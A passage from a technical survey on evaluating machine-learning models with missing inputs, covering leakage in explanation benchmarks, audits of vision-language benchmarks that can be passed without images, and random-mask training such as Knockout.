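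One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, for instance by using one place for threes and another for eights. A classifier retrained on images masked this way can learn the same code.

Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, EVAL-X, trains on random masks instead. Each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, whatever the image shows, so the evaluator cannot learn to infer the answer from the mask's position. The evaluator receives the explanation method's selected pixels only after training.

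| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's score fell to about the level of guessing among ten digits. Like L2X, INVASE trains its selector and predictor together. In the researchers' own method, REAL-X, the predictor learns from random masks, as EVAL-X does. When two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and the next best method had 2.29. *F-Fidelity* (2024) likewise avoids leakage by fine-tuning on masks that don't depend on the explanation.

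A high EVAL-X score does not prove that an explanation describes the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed fake explanations of film-review classifications, using only the label that the model had predicted and how strongly each word was associated with that label. With ten words per review, EVAL-X accuracy was 83.7%. The chosen words do predict the label, so EVAL-X is right about the data, but they were chosen without checking whether the model used them.

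### A better score from a worse map

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) proves that an importance map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the answer be X1. Half the time the map is (2, 1), meaning that the model relies on X1, and half the time it is (1, 2), meaning that the model relies on X2. ROAR at the 50% level sets the higher-scoring input to zero.

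If we replace the first score in each map with the sum of both scores, and the second with that sum minus a small number ε, both maps become (3, 3 − ε). The new map is therefore the same whatever the model relies on.

| Map | What ROAR leaves | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on the model | X2 half the time, X1 the other half | 75% |
| (3, 3 − ε) always | X2 | 50% |

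ROAR counts lower accuracy as better, so the uninformative map ranks first. That map happens to point to the input that holds the answer, which improves its ROAR result whether or not the model used that input. The example proves only that such a case is possible. If the new scores were reversed, ROAR would always keep X1 and accuracy would be 100%.

To see how often scores improve in practice, Song and colleagues altered importance maps by blurring them or by max-pooling, which replaces each value in the map with the highest value nearby. Neither operation uses the image or the model. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and max-pooling improved it in 74. ROAD scores improved about as often, in 78 comparisons with blurring and 76 with max-pooling.

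Song and colleagues argue from the data processing inequality, which implies that processing a map cannot add information about the model. But the inequality concerns Shannon information, and processing can make information more usable without adding any, as with the encrypted messages. If a map consists of correct scores plus random noise in each pixel, blurring averages out some of the noise and may give a more accurate ranking. The improved ROAR scores alone therefore don't prove that ROAR is at fault.

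Their comparison of two random masks is more convincing because neither mask depends on the model. One mask removed scattered pixels from the bird photographs in the CUB-200 dataset, and the other removed a single rectangle.

| Share of the photograph removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one block | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

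A network can largely infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a whole object, such as a bird, once all its pixels are gone. An explanation method can therefore score better than ROAR's usual control, which removes scattered random pixels, merely by removing connected areas. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Across the methods that Song and colleagues tested, mask smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. They recommend reporting smoothness alongside ROAR scores. Random maps blurred to the same smoothness would also make a fairer control.

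### What a drop means, and what no drop means

Retraining supports the firmest conclusions when the same input is removed from every example, as when a clinic stops measuring one blood marker. The mask is then identical for every patient, so it cannot leak the diagnosis. If a fairly trained new model performs worse, this kind of model could not get all of the marker's usable information from the other inputs. If it performs no worse, the clinic can do without the marker as long as the other inputs remain.

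When an explanation method chooses different pixels to remove from each photograph, finding no drop in accuracy after retraining proves much less. The method may have chosen useless pixels, but there are also several ways that accuracy can hold up when the explanation is correct.

| Possible cause of unchanged accuracy | How to check |
|---|---|
| The removed pixels were useless | Keep only those pixels and retrain, with random masks of the same shape as a control |
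| Other pixels hold the same information | Recalculate the scores after each round of removal |
| The mask reveals the answer | Train a model on the masks alone |
| Pixels with negative scores remain as clues | Rank by the size of the score and ignore its sign |

If performance drops more than it does under random removal, that is good evidence that the removed pixels held information the rest could not replace, provided that the random masks have a similar shape. Concluding that the original model used those pixels also relies on the similarity between it and the retrained models.

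Researchers still sometimes draw that inference from the accuracy curve. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% when its method removed half the pixels, the steepest fall among the methods it compared. It concludes that its method most accurately finds the features essential to the model's decisions. The curve shows that the removed pixels were hard to replace. To support the stronger conclusion, the researchers would also need to rule out an effect of mask shape and test the original model.

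## Checking whether a benchmark can be passed without the input it tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks for vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, are meant to measure how well a model understands images. If a model can work out the answers from the question text alone, it may score well while making little use of the images.

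Researchers use two tests to check whether a benchmark can be passed without its images. A blind test, which is a shown/hidden test, gives a finished model the questions without the images. The other is a hidden/hidden test, in which researchers train a partial-input model on the text of the questions and their answers, then test it on new questions, also without images. This second test estimates how much usable information the text holds.

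Either of the two audits can give the higher score. A finished model may do badly in a blind test because it refuses to answer, or because it has never learned that most counting questions in this benchmark have the answer "2". Training on the benchmark's text can fix both problems. But a large finished model may have learned facts, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, that a small partial-input model won't learn from the benchmark's other questions.

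### Hypothesis-only models and missing questions

Partial-input models became common in research on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs, the premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple model on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the right label 67.0% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) reported in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that BERT scored 70.10% with the hypothesis alone and 88.28% with both sentences. The models could often predict the label from the hypothesis because crowdworkers tended to use particular words when they wrote contradictions.

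In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT to find the answer to a question in a passage, and shortened or removed the questions only at test time. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
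| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

The SQuAD score of 49.5 is probably an effect of the scoring rather than evidence that a model can pass much of the test without a question. About half of the test questions have no answer in the passage, so replying "no answer" every time would score about 50. Sen and Saffari attribute the rise from 22.8 to 49.5 mainly to these unanswerable questions. An audit should therefore always include the score of the best constant answer.

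The first-word results are more informative. A question's first word can indicate the type of answer, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". A crude program that used the first word to decide whether to pick the first person, date or place in the passage reached over 40% of BERT's full score on every dataset except NewsQA.

### Training on the test set

Most vision-language benchmarks consist only of test questions, which leaves nothing to train a partial-input model on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers use the test questions themselves before they release a benchmark:

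1. Divide the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Test the model on the fifth fold.
4. Repeat with a new copy of the model until each fold has served once as the test fold, then average the scores.

Each question's score comes from a model that never trained on that question, so memorising the answers cannot raise the result. The researchers used Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The whole procedure took 36 minutes on one processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. On numerical questions, a close answer earns partial credit. Subtracting the model's score before training from its score after training shows how much it learned from the benchmark's own text.

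| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | Blind accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, and both scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a blind test, the two benchmarks would therefore look equally dependent on images. After training, the score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, whose designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the images.

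VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, and a program generates most of its questions from templates. Over half of its counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench, which also uses templates, has similar patterns. Some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that include them, and a bookcase is the correct answer in none of the 42 that include one.

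This test uses correct answers from the other folds, which a model under evaluation never receives, but developers can train a model on questions from the same templates without touching the test set. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 such questions about other rooms and used them to train the video model LLaVA-Video-7B. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. Much of the apparent improvement in vision may therefore come from learning the usual answers. Such training can also leave a model undertrained on the videos themselves.

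#### Why MMMU gives the opposite result

MMMU contains university-level questions from many subjects. Training on its text did not help Qwen2-7B, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, even with refusals counted as wrong. Brown and colleagues conclude that models which succeed on MMMU without the images rely mostly on knowledge they had before encountering the benchmark. For example, a chemistry question may need a fact that no other question in the test set contains.

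GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B differ in many ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. A comparison within the LLaVA-OneVision family of models supports the same conclusion. Blind scores on MMMU rose with the size of the language model, and moving to a larger one added more points than supplying the images did. On VSI-Bench, blind scores stayed flat as the language model grew.

The MMMU gain also depends on the scoring rule. It is −0.7 points when measured by the probability of the correct option, but 5.4 points when measured by the share of questions on which the correct option ranks first. This can happen when training makes a model less confident. For example, if the probabilities of the correct options for two questions change from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.45 and 0.45, the average stays the same, but the correct option may now rank first in both questions instead of one. MMMU's learnable patterns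 are probably weak under either rule, but the negative gain does not prove that there are none.

#### Related questions and removed questions

Random folds can put two questions about the same room in different folds, so the model can learn something about the room from one question and use it to answer the other. Keeping all the questions about a room in one fold prevents this. On VSI-Bench as a whole, this grouping reduced Qwen2-7B's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the gain came from patterns shared across rooms. The score of a simpler audit with a random forest fell more, from 43.0 to 38.8.

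Brown and colleagues also removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, using hand-written rules to find those with predictable answers. For the LLaVA-Video model trained on template questions, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The rules also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the reduced set are not comparable with scores on the original.

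### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Finished models given a blind test often describe an image that does not exist. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call such an answer a "mirage" if it shows no sign of doubt. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subject areas and sent them to leading models without any images. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave a specific Texas plate. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models.

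*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when the image is missing, a model trained only on questions with images in effect fills in the images that usually accompany such a question and answers accordingly. If so, its answers approximate the weighted average described earlier, which would explain why blind answers are so often right. The guess may be reasonable, but the model presents it as an observation. The explanation is plausible, although it starts from an assumption about how models fill in the missing image.

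#### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues measure how much of a model's benchmark accuracy survives without images:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%.

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (47.9%) without images. Its accuracy with images was 76.0%, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is 63%. Each of the four models tested had an average mirage score between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks. The average for each benchmark across the four models ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

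The study states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, but its own counts include exceptions. Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 32.1% of microscopy questions (335 of 1,042) without images and 68.8% with them. The images therefore added 36.7 points, and the mirage score for this model and benchmark would be 47%.

Another weakness is that the score gives full credit for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random without images and gets 70% right with them has a mirage score of 71%, although it can answer nothing from the text. Subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, *c*, from both figures removes this effect:

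(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, with *c* = 25% for four options, the result is 45% instead of 63%.

Asadi and colleagues also got stronger evidence about one benchmark by training a partial-input model. They trained a text-only language model with three billion weights on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it did better than every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA therefore cannot by itself show that a model can read X-rays.

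#### What the score does not prove

A high mirage score does not prove that a model ignores images when it has them. Suppose a model answers 48 of 100 questions without images and 76 with them. It may answer the same 48 from the text in both tests, or it may examine the image whenever there is one and rely on the text alone only when the image is missing. Either behavior could produce these scores. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images.

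Comparing individual answers is also inconclusive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) label an answer "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image. A model that reads a scan correctly will give the same answer as it guessed without the scan whenever that guess was right. A better test changes the image so that the correct answer changes too, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

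### Separating knowledge from luck

Later audits in 2026 found high blind scores for newer models on many benchmarks. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks, without the videos or subtitles.

| Accuracy without video (%) | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
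| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Newer models can answer many of the remaining questions without it, so audits need to be repeated as models improve. Some answers can be guessed from the question alone. For example, one question asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, and the answer is that it becomes more colourful. Zhang and colleagues also found that training a model only on questions that needed the video or image improved its scores by up to 6.2 points over training on the full dataset, which fits the earlier account of undertraining.

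They conclude that text alone is enough for 40–60% of the questions in these benchmarks. That is too high if it counts lucky guesses as answerable. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on VideoMME, *k* is 44%, not 58%. For GPT-5 it is 31%, not 48%. These are still large shares.

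Luck matters even more when an audit counts the questions that at least one of several models answers correctly. Ahmed and colleagues report that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of questions. This figure can only rise as researchers add models. A cleaning procedure from Asadi and colleagues, which removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, has the same problem because it removes every question that any candidate model answers correctly without the image. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 58% of them, so the procedure would remove more than half of a benchmark even if every question required the image.

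Asking each question several times reduces the effect of luck. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and collected eight answers to each question from each model. It removed a question if more than half of the 40 answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions, which eliminated 40.7% of the questions. Average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU.

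Scores are lower on harder questions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 scientific questions each. The models answered 35.5% correctly with the images and 21.0% without them. Only 9.2% of the text-only replies mentioned that necessary images were missing.

#### A shuffled comparison

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) measured how often models score the same with and without images by chance. They gave MMStar's 1,500 questions to three small models and found that the models' average accuracy was the same either way on 303 questions (20.2%). They then shuffled the results without images among the questions 999 times, which kept each model's overall accuracy but broke any connection between a question and its result without images. After shuffling, accuracy with and without images was still the same on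 an average of 17.0% of questions, so only the remaining 3.2 percentage points are evidence about the questions themselves.

Even among the real ties, a model cannot answer every question from text alone. All three models were wrong on 164 of the 303 both with and without the image, and all three answered only 26 correctly without it. The excess over the shuffled results was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and in mathematics (6.6 points), where general knowledge could plausibly replace the image.

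### What success and failure can prove

If a partial-input model does well, the benchmark can be passed without the hidden input, but the benchmark may still have shortcuts even if the model does badly. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with versions of SNLI that a full-input model could solve trivially. In one version, they copied each example three times, once for each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A hypothesis-only model then gets the same sentence with three different labels and can do no better than chance, while a full-input model can copy the label from the premise.

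A premise-only model would discover that trick, so they built another version in which no part gives the answer away. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| **C in premise** | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
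| **E in premise** | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so either code word alone leaves all three labels equally likely. If the examples consist only of code words, no premise-only or hypothesis-only model can beat chance. A model that sees both words can look up the answer without understanding any language.

Vision-language benchmarks could contain the same kind of shortcut. Suppose that for scans from one hospital, the answer is usually "yes" to questions about fractures and "no" to questions about tumours, and that the reverse holds for scans from another hospital. The question and the scanner's visual style together give away the answer, though neither does alone, so hiding only the image or only the question would not reveal the problem.

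Feng and colleagues looked for similar patterns in the real SNLI by adding the last noun of the premise to the input of a hypothesis-only model. Accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, a net gain equal to 15% of the examples the model had failed with the hypothesis alone. They regard this as a shortcut because one noun seems useless to a person, which is debatable. In one of their examples, adding the noun "camera" led the model to correctly label the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. People usually smile for cameras, so the noun is weak but genuine evidence about the scene.

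#### When a full-input model uses the context anyway

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a partial-input model's success that full-input models also ignore the rest of the input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether RoBERTa does this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected examples whose label a partial-input model, or a simple model based on short word sequences, had predicted correctly. They then rewrote the context by hand to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis.

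For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field. In the edited premise, an ox carries her across the Sahara, which implies the hypothesis. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times and get the edited example wrong.

The full-input model averaged 73% accuracy on 300 edited SNLI examples and about 75% on another 300 examples from a related task, deciding whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The word-sequence model scored only 16% and 24.3% respectively, so the edits had not simply introduced obvious new clues. RoBERTa had clearly learned to use the context, even though its training data allowed it to ignore much of the context.

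However, while accuracy was between 76% and 90% in five of the six SNLI categories, it was only 42% when the edit changed the relation from "neither" to "implies". The wording of the hypothesis may still have influenced the model in that category, or the edited examples may have been harder. When a partial-input model succeeds, it is therefore worth testing how a full-input model uses its inputs, and edited examples are a good way to do this.

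### Running an audit and reporting it

The following procedure combines the two audits.

1. **Define the hidden input.** Remove it from every question, along with captions, file names and any other text that describes it. Keep everything else the same.
2. **Calculate the baselines.** These are the accuracy from random guessing, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer, and the share of ties after shuffling the blind results.
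3. **Run blind tests on several strong models.** Use the normal prompt first, without mentioning that anything is missing. Then repeat the test with an instruction to guess.
4. **Train a partial-input model.** Use separate training data if it exists, and also test for patterns in the test set with held-out folds. Keep questions about the same image together, and compare the model's score with its score before training.
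5. **Hide the other parts in turn.** *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish vision-language benchmark, includes a test without the question as well as one without the image.
6. **Review the suspicious questions by hand.** If the designers remove any, they should compare the result with random removal and audit the remaining questions again.
7. **Edit the hidden input to test a particular model.** Change the image so that the correct answer changes, and measure how often the model's answer changes with it.

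The wording in step 3 matters. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was gone and asked for a best guess. An audit that announces the removal may therefore underestimate what a model can do without images. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) leaves out the announcement for this reason.

Auditors should decide in advance how to score refusals. Suppose a model answers 40% of four-option questions and gets half of those right. Its blind accuracy is 20% if refusals count as wrong, 35% if each refusal gets the 25% credit expected from guessing, and 50% if refusals are left out. The last figure is the most misleading, because the model may have answered only the easiest questions. In the MMStar audit, when the images were withheld, gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, compared with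 only 1.1% for another model. Auditors should publish each model's refusal rate next to its accuracy, and count empty replies separately from explicit statements that the image is missing.

A report should also give the models' exact versions, the date, the prompts, the scoring rule and the score with all inputs present. Auditors should include confidence intervals and check how much the results change when one model is left out. Degtiarev and colleagues found that the raw share of ties on MMStar varied by 14.2 points between sets of models, while the excess over the shuffled results varied by only 4.6. An auditor could report their main finding in one sentence: three named models gained no accuracy from the image on 20.2% of MMStar's questions (95% interval 18.2% to 22.3%), compared with 17.0% expected by chance.

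## Training one model to cope with any missing input

A hospital that may receive any combination of four kinds of brain scan would need 15 models to handle each combination separately. Random-mask training produces a single model that accepts any combination. During training, the developers hide a random set of each patient's scans, mark which ones are missing, and leave the correct answer unchanged.

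### Why random masks lead to correct predictions

Let *m* be the mask, *v* the inputs that remain visible, and q(y | v, m) the probability that the model gives to the answer *y*. Log loss charges the model −log q for the correct answer. The average over all masks and examples is

L = Σₘ p(m) · E[−log q(y | v, m)],

where p(m) is how often training uses the mask *m*. For each mask, the average loss has two parts:

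E[−log q(y | v, m)] = H(y | v, m) + E[KL(p(y | v, m) ‖ q(y | v, m))].

The term H is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when only *v* and *m* are available, and training cannot reduce it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is zero only if the two agree. A model with enough capacity can make them agree for every mask at once, in which case it outputs p(y | v, m).

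If the developers draw the masks independently of the data, the mask provides no evidence about the answer, so p(y | v, m) = p(y | v). This is the weighted average defined earlier, taken over the hidden values, and the model learns it without estimating those values.

In the earlier example, where a test is right 90% of the time, a model trained with random masks learns to answer with 90% confidence when it has the test result and 50% when it doesn't. Its average losses are 0.47 bits and 1 bit, the same as those of two separate models, so the mismatch loss is zero.

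*Knockout* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for its version of random-mask training. It describes L as a sum of prediction tasks, one per mask, each weighted by p(m). With unlimited capacity and data, the weights do not affect the solution as long as none is zero. If training never uses a particular mask, the loss does not constrain the model's output for it. The model must also be able to distinguish a hidden input from a real value.

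### When the mask depends on the data

Real records often lack a value for a reason. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease. Doctors order a blood test for 80% of the patients with the disease and 20% of the others, based on symptoms that the records omit. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 with the disease and 720 without it have no test result. A model trained on these records will learn to predict a 2.7% chance of disease (20/740) for a patient with no result, which is correct as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. If the laboratory closes and nobody has a result, the correct figure is 10%.

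Random masks do not solve this problem if the model receives the same input for both kinds of gap. If the developers also hide the results of half of all patients at random, 60 patients with the disease and 810 without it have no visible result. The model then learns that a patient with no visible result has a 6.9% probability of disease, which is wrong in both situations.

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is two replacement values, one for gaps already in the records and another for values hidden at random. The random masks also cover values that were already missing, so the second replacement value is equally common among healthy and sick patients. The model learns 2.7% for the first and 10% for the second, and users choose the one that fits the reason for the gap.

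Masks can depend on the data in a limited way without changing the prediction. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | v, m) = p(y | v) · p(m | v, y) / p(m | v).

If the chance of a mask depends only on values that remain visible, the two probabilities of *m* are equal and cancel. *Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for language models that learn to fill in masked words. In the clinic, skipping an expensive marker whenever a cheap one is normal would be harmless, provided the cheap one stays on record.

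Adding random masks can undo this protection. If a random mask hides the cheap marker, the model can infer from the gap in the expensive one that the cheap one was normal. This is another reason to give the two kinds of gap different replacement values.

### The two-input example with random masks

In the earlier example, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and Y equals X1 plus noise with a variance of 0.1. Suppose the developers replace X1 with zero in a random half of the training examples, and train a linear model without marking which ones. The model has to use the same weights, w₁ and w₂, in both cases. With squared error, the best weights satisfy

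0.5·w₁ + 0.45·w₂ = 0.5
0.45·w₁ + w₂ = 0.9.

The numbers on the left are the average squares and products of the inputs after masking, and those on the right are the average products of each input with Y. The solution is w₁ = 0.32 and w₂ = 0.76. The error is 0.21 on full inputs and 0.31 on masked ones.

A model that has an input indicating whether X1 is missing, and can use different weights for each case, outputs X1 when it is present and 0.9·X2 when it is missing. Its errors are 0.10 and 0.29 respectively, the lowest possible for each case.

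| Training | Weights on X1 and X2 | Error, full input | Error, X1 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 never hidden | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| X1 hidden 10% of the time, model not told | 0.70 and 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| X1 hidden 50% of the time, model not told | 0.32 and 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| X1 hidden 90% of the time, model not told | 0.21 and 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Model told, with separate weights for each case | 1 and 0, or 0 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

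The masking rate strongly affects the model with one pair of weights, because improving its predictions in one case worsens them in the other. The rate does not affect the model with two pairs if there is plenty of data.

Missing inputs are usually marked with a mask indicator, an extra input that is 1 when X1 is missing and 0 when it is present. Adding this indicator to the linear model would not help, because it could only shift all the masked predictions by a constant, and the best constant here is zero. The model has to multiply the indicator by X2, which a neural network can learn to do but a plain linear model cannot. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective with small models or little data.

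### Random masks in practice

Knockout leaves about half of the training batches complete. In the others, it hides each input, or each group of inputs, independently at random. The value that replaces a hidden input should be one that real data rarely or never contain.

| Kind of input | Replacement value in Knockout |
|---|---|
| Category | An additional category |
| Number with a limited range | −1, after scaling the range to between 0 and 1 |
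| Number with no limits | 10 or −10, after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Image | All zeros, or the mean image |

Missing images are filled with a mean image instead of −1, because −1 made training unstable. A mean image is still easy to recognise as a replacement because real images rarely resemble it, whereas the mean of a single number is an ordinary value. In simulations with nine inputs, up to three of them missing, unusual replacement values generally gave lower errors than means. Both kinds of random-mask training did better than a full-input model whose missing inputs were filled in with means or random-forest predictions.

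The researchers also tested Knockout on predicting which patients with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's disease within five years. They hid each input in turn, and in the large majority of cases Knockout did better than a model trained without random masks. On three-dimensional brain scans, Knockout outlined tumours more accurately than a full-input model for every combination of missing scans.

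Results for detecting prostate cancer were less consistent. The table shows F1 scores for combinations of three kinds of scan (T2, ADC and DWI). The full-input model received zeros in place of the internal features from missing scans. The last column shows scores for the averaged predictions of three models, each trained on one kind of scan.

| Scans available | Full-input model | Knockout | Average of single-scan models |
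|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 0.432 | 0.639 | 0.212 |
| ADC | 0.687 | 0.601 | 0.373 |
| DWI | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.285 |
| ADC and DWI | 0.706 | 0.677 | 0.327 |
| T2 and DWI | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.181 |
| T2 and ADC | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.337 |
| All three | 0.673 | 0.688 | 0.305 |

Knockout helped most when ADC was missing, but the full-input model was better in all three cases where ADC was present and at least one other scan was missing. The full-input model also scored higher without T2 (0.706) than with all three scans (0.673). More information cannot make the best possible prediction worse, so this model was evidently far from optimal and did not meet the theory's assumption of a perfect learner.

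Hase and colleagues use a simpler procedure for text. For every example in a training batch, they add a masked copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This doubles the number of examples the model processes at each step. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on complete text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

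The large differences between ways of removing words, described earlier, also almost disappeared. The largest remaining difference was 2.23 points, between setting the attention mask and replacing words with zeros when 80% of the words were missing. The theory predicts this, since any replacement works if the model has learned what that replacement means. The researchers left out sampled replacements because generating them during training took too much computation.

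Training with masked copies also changes how explanation methods score. A standard test removes the words an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence drops. The drop was often much smaller after training with masked copies, by up to 24.16 points for explanations found by random search. Hase and colleagues interpret this to mean that unfamiliar inputs had made it easy to push the original models' confidence to an extreme.

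### Alternatives to random masks

Training a separate model for each combination of inputs avoids any compromise between combinations, and is practical for four scans but not for 43 measurements, which have almost nine trillion combinations. Separate models also cannot share what they learn. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare Knockout with models trained for each combination because that would have taken too much computation. They compared it with an average of single-scan models, which is a much weaker baseline because none of those models learned to combine scans. A developer who expects only a few combinations should train a dedicated model for each of the most common ones and compare it with the single model. If the dedicated model does better, the single model still has some mismatch loss.

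Imputation (filling in the missing values) lets the developer keep a model trained on complete inputs. Averaging over several sampled values, as described earlier, is more accurate than using a single estimate but works poorly for large inputs such as images. If the only problem is poorly adjusted class scores, correcting the outputs with MCal takes even less work.

**Worst-case training** prepares a model for losing the inputs whose removal does the most damage, instead of random ones. Globerson and Roweis developed it for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers, in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006). An input with value xⱼ and weight wⱼ adds y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the score for the correct class, where the label *y* is +1 or −1. The usual training loss is zero if the total is at least 1, and 1 minus the total otherwise. Their method subtracts the *K* largest contributions from each example's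 total before calculating the loss.

For example, suppose three words in an email contribute 3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the correct class. The total is 3.3, so the ordinary loss is zero. With K = 1, the method removes the strongest word, leaving a total of 0.3 and a loss of 0.7. To reduce this loss, training has to put more weight on the other words. This works against the kind of undertraining that made Pomerleau's vehicle dependent on a ditch.

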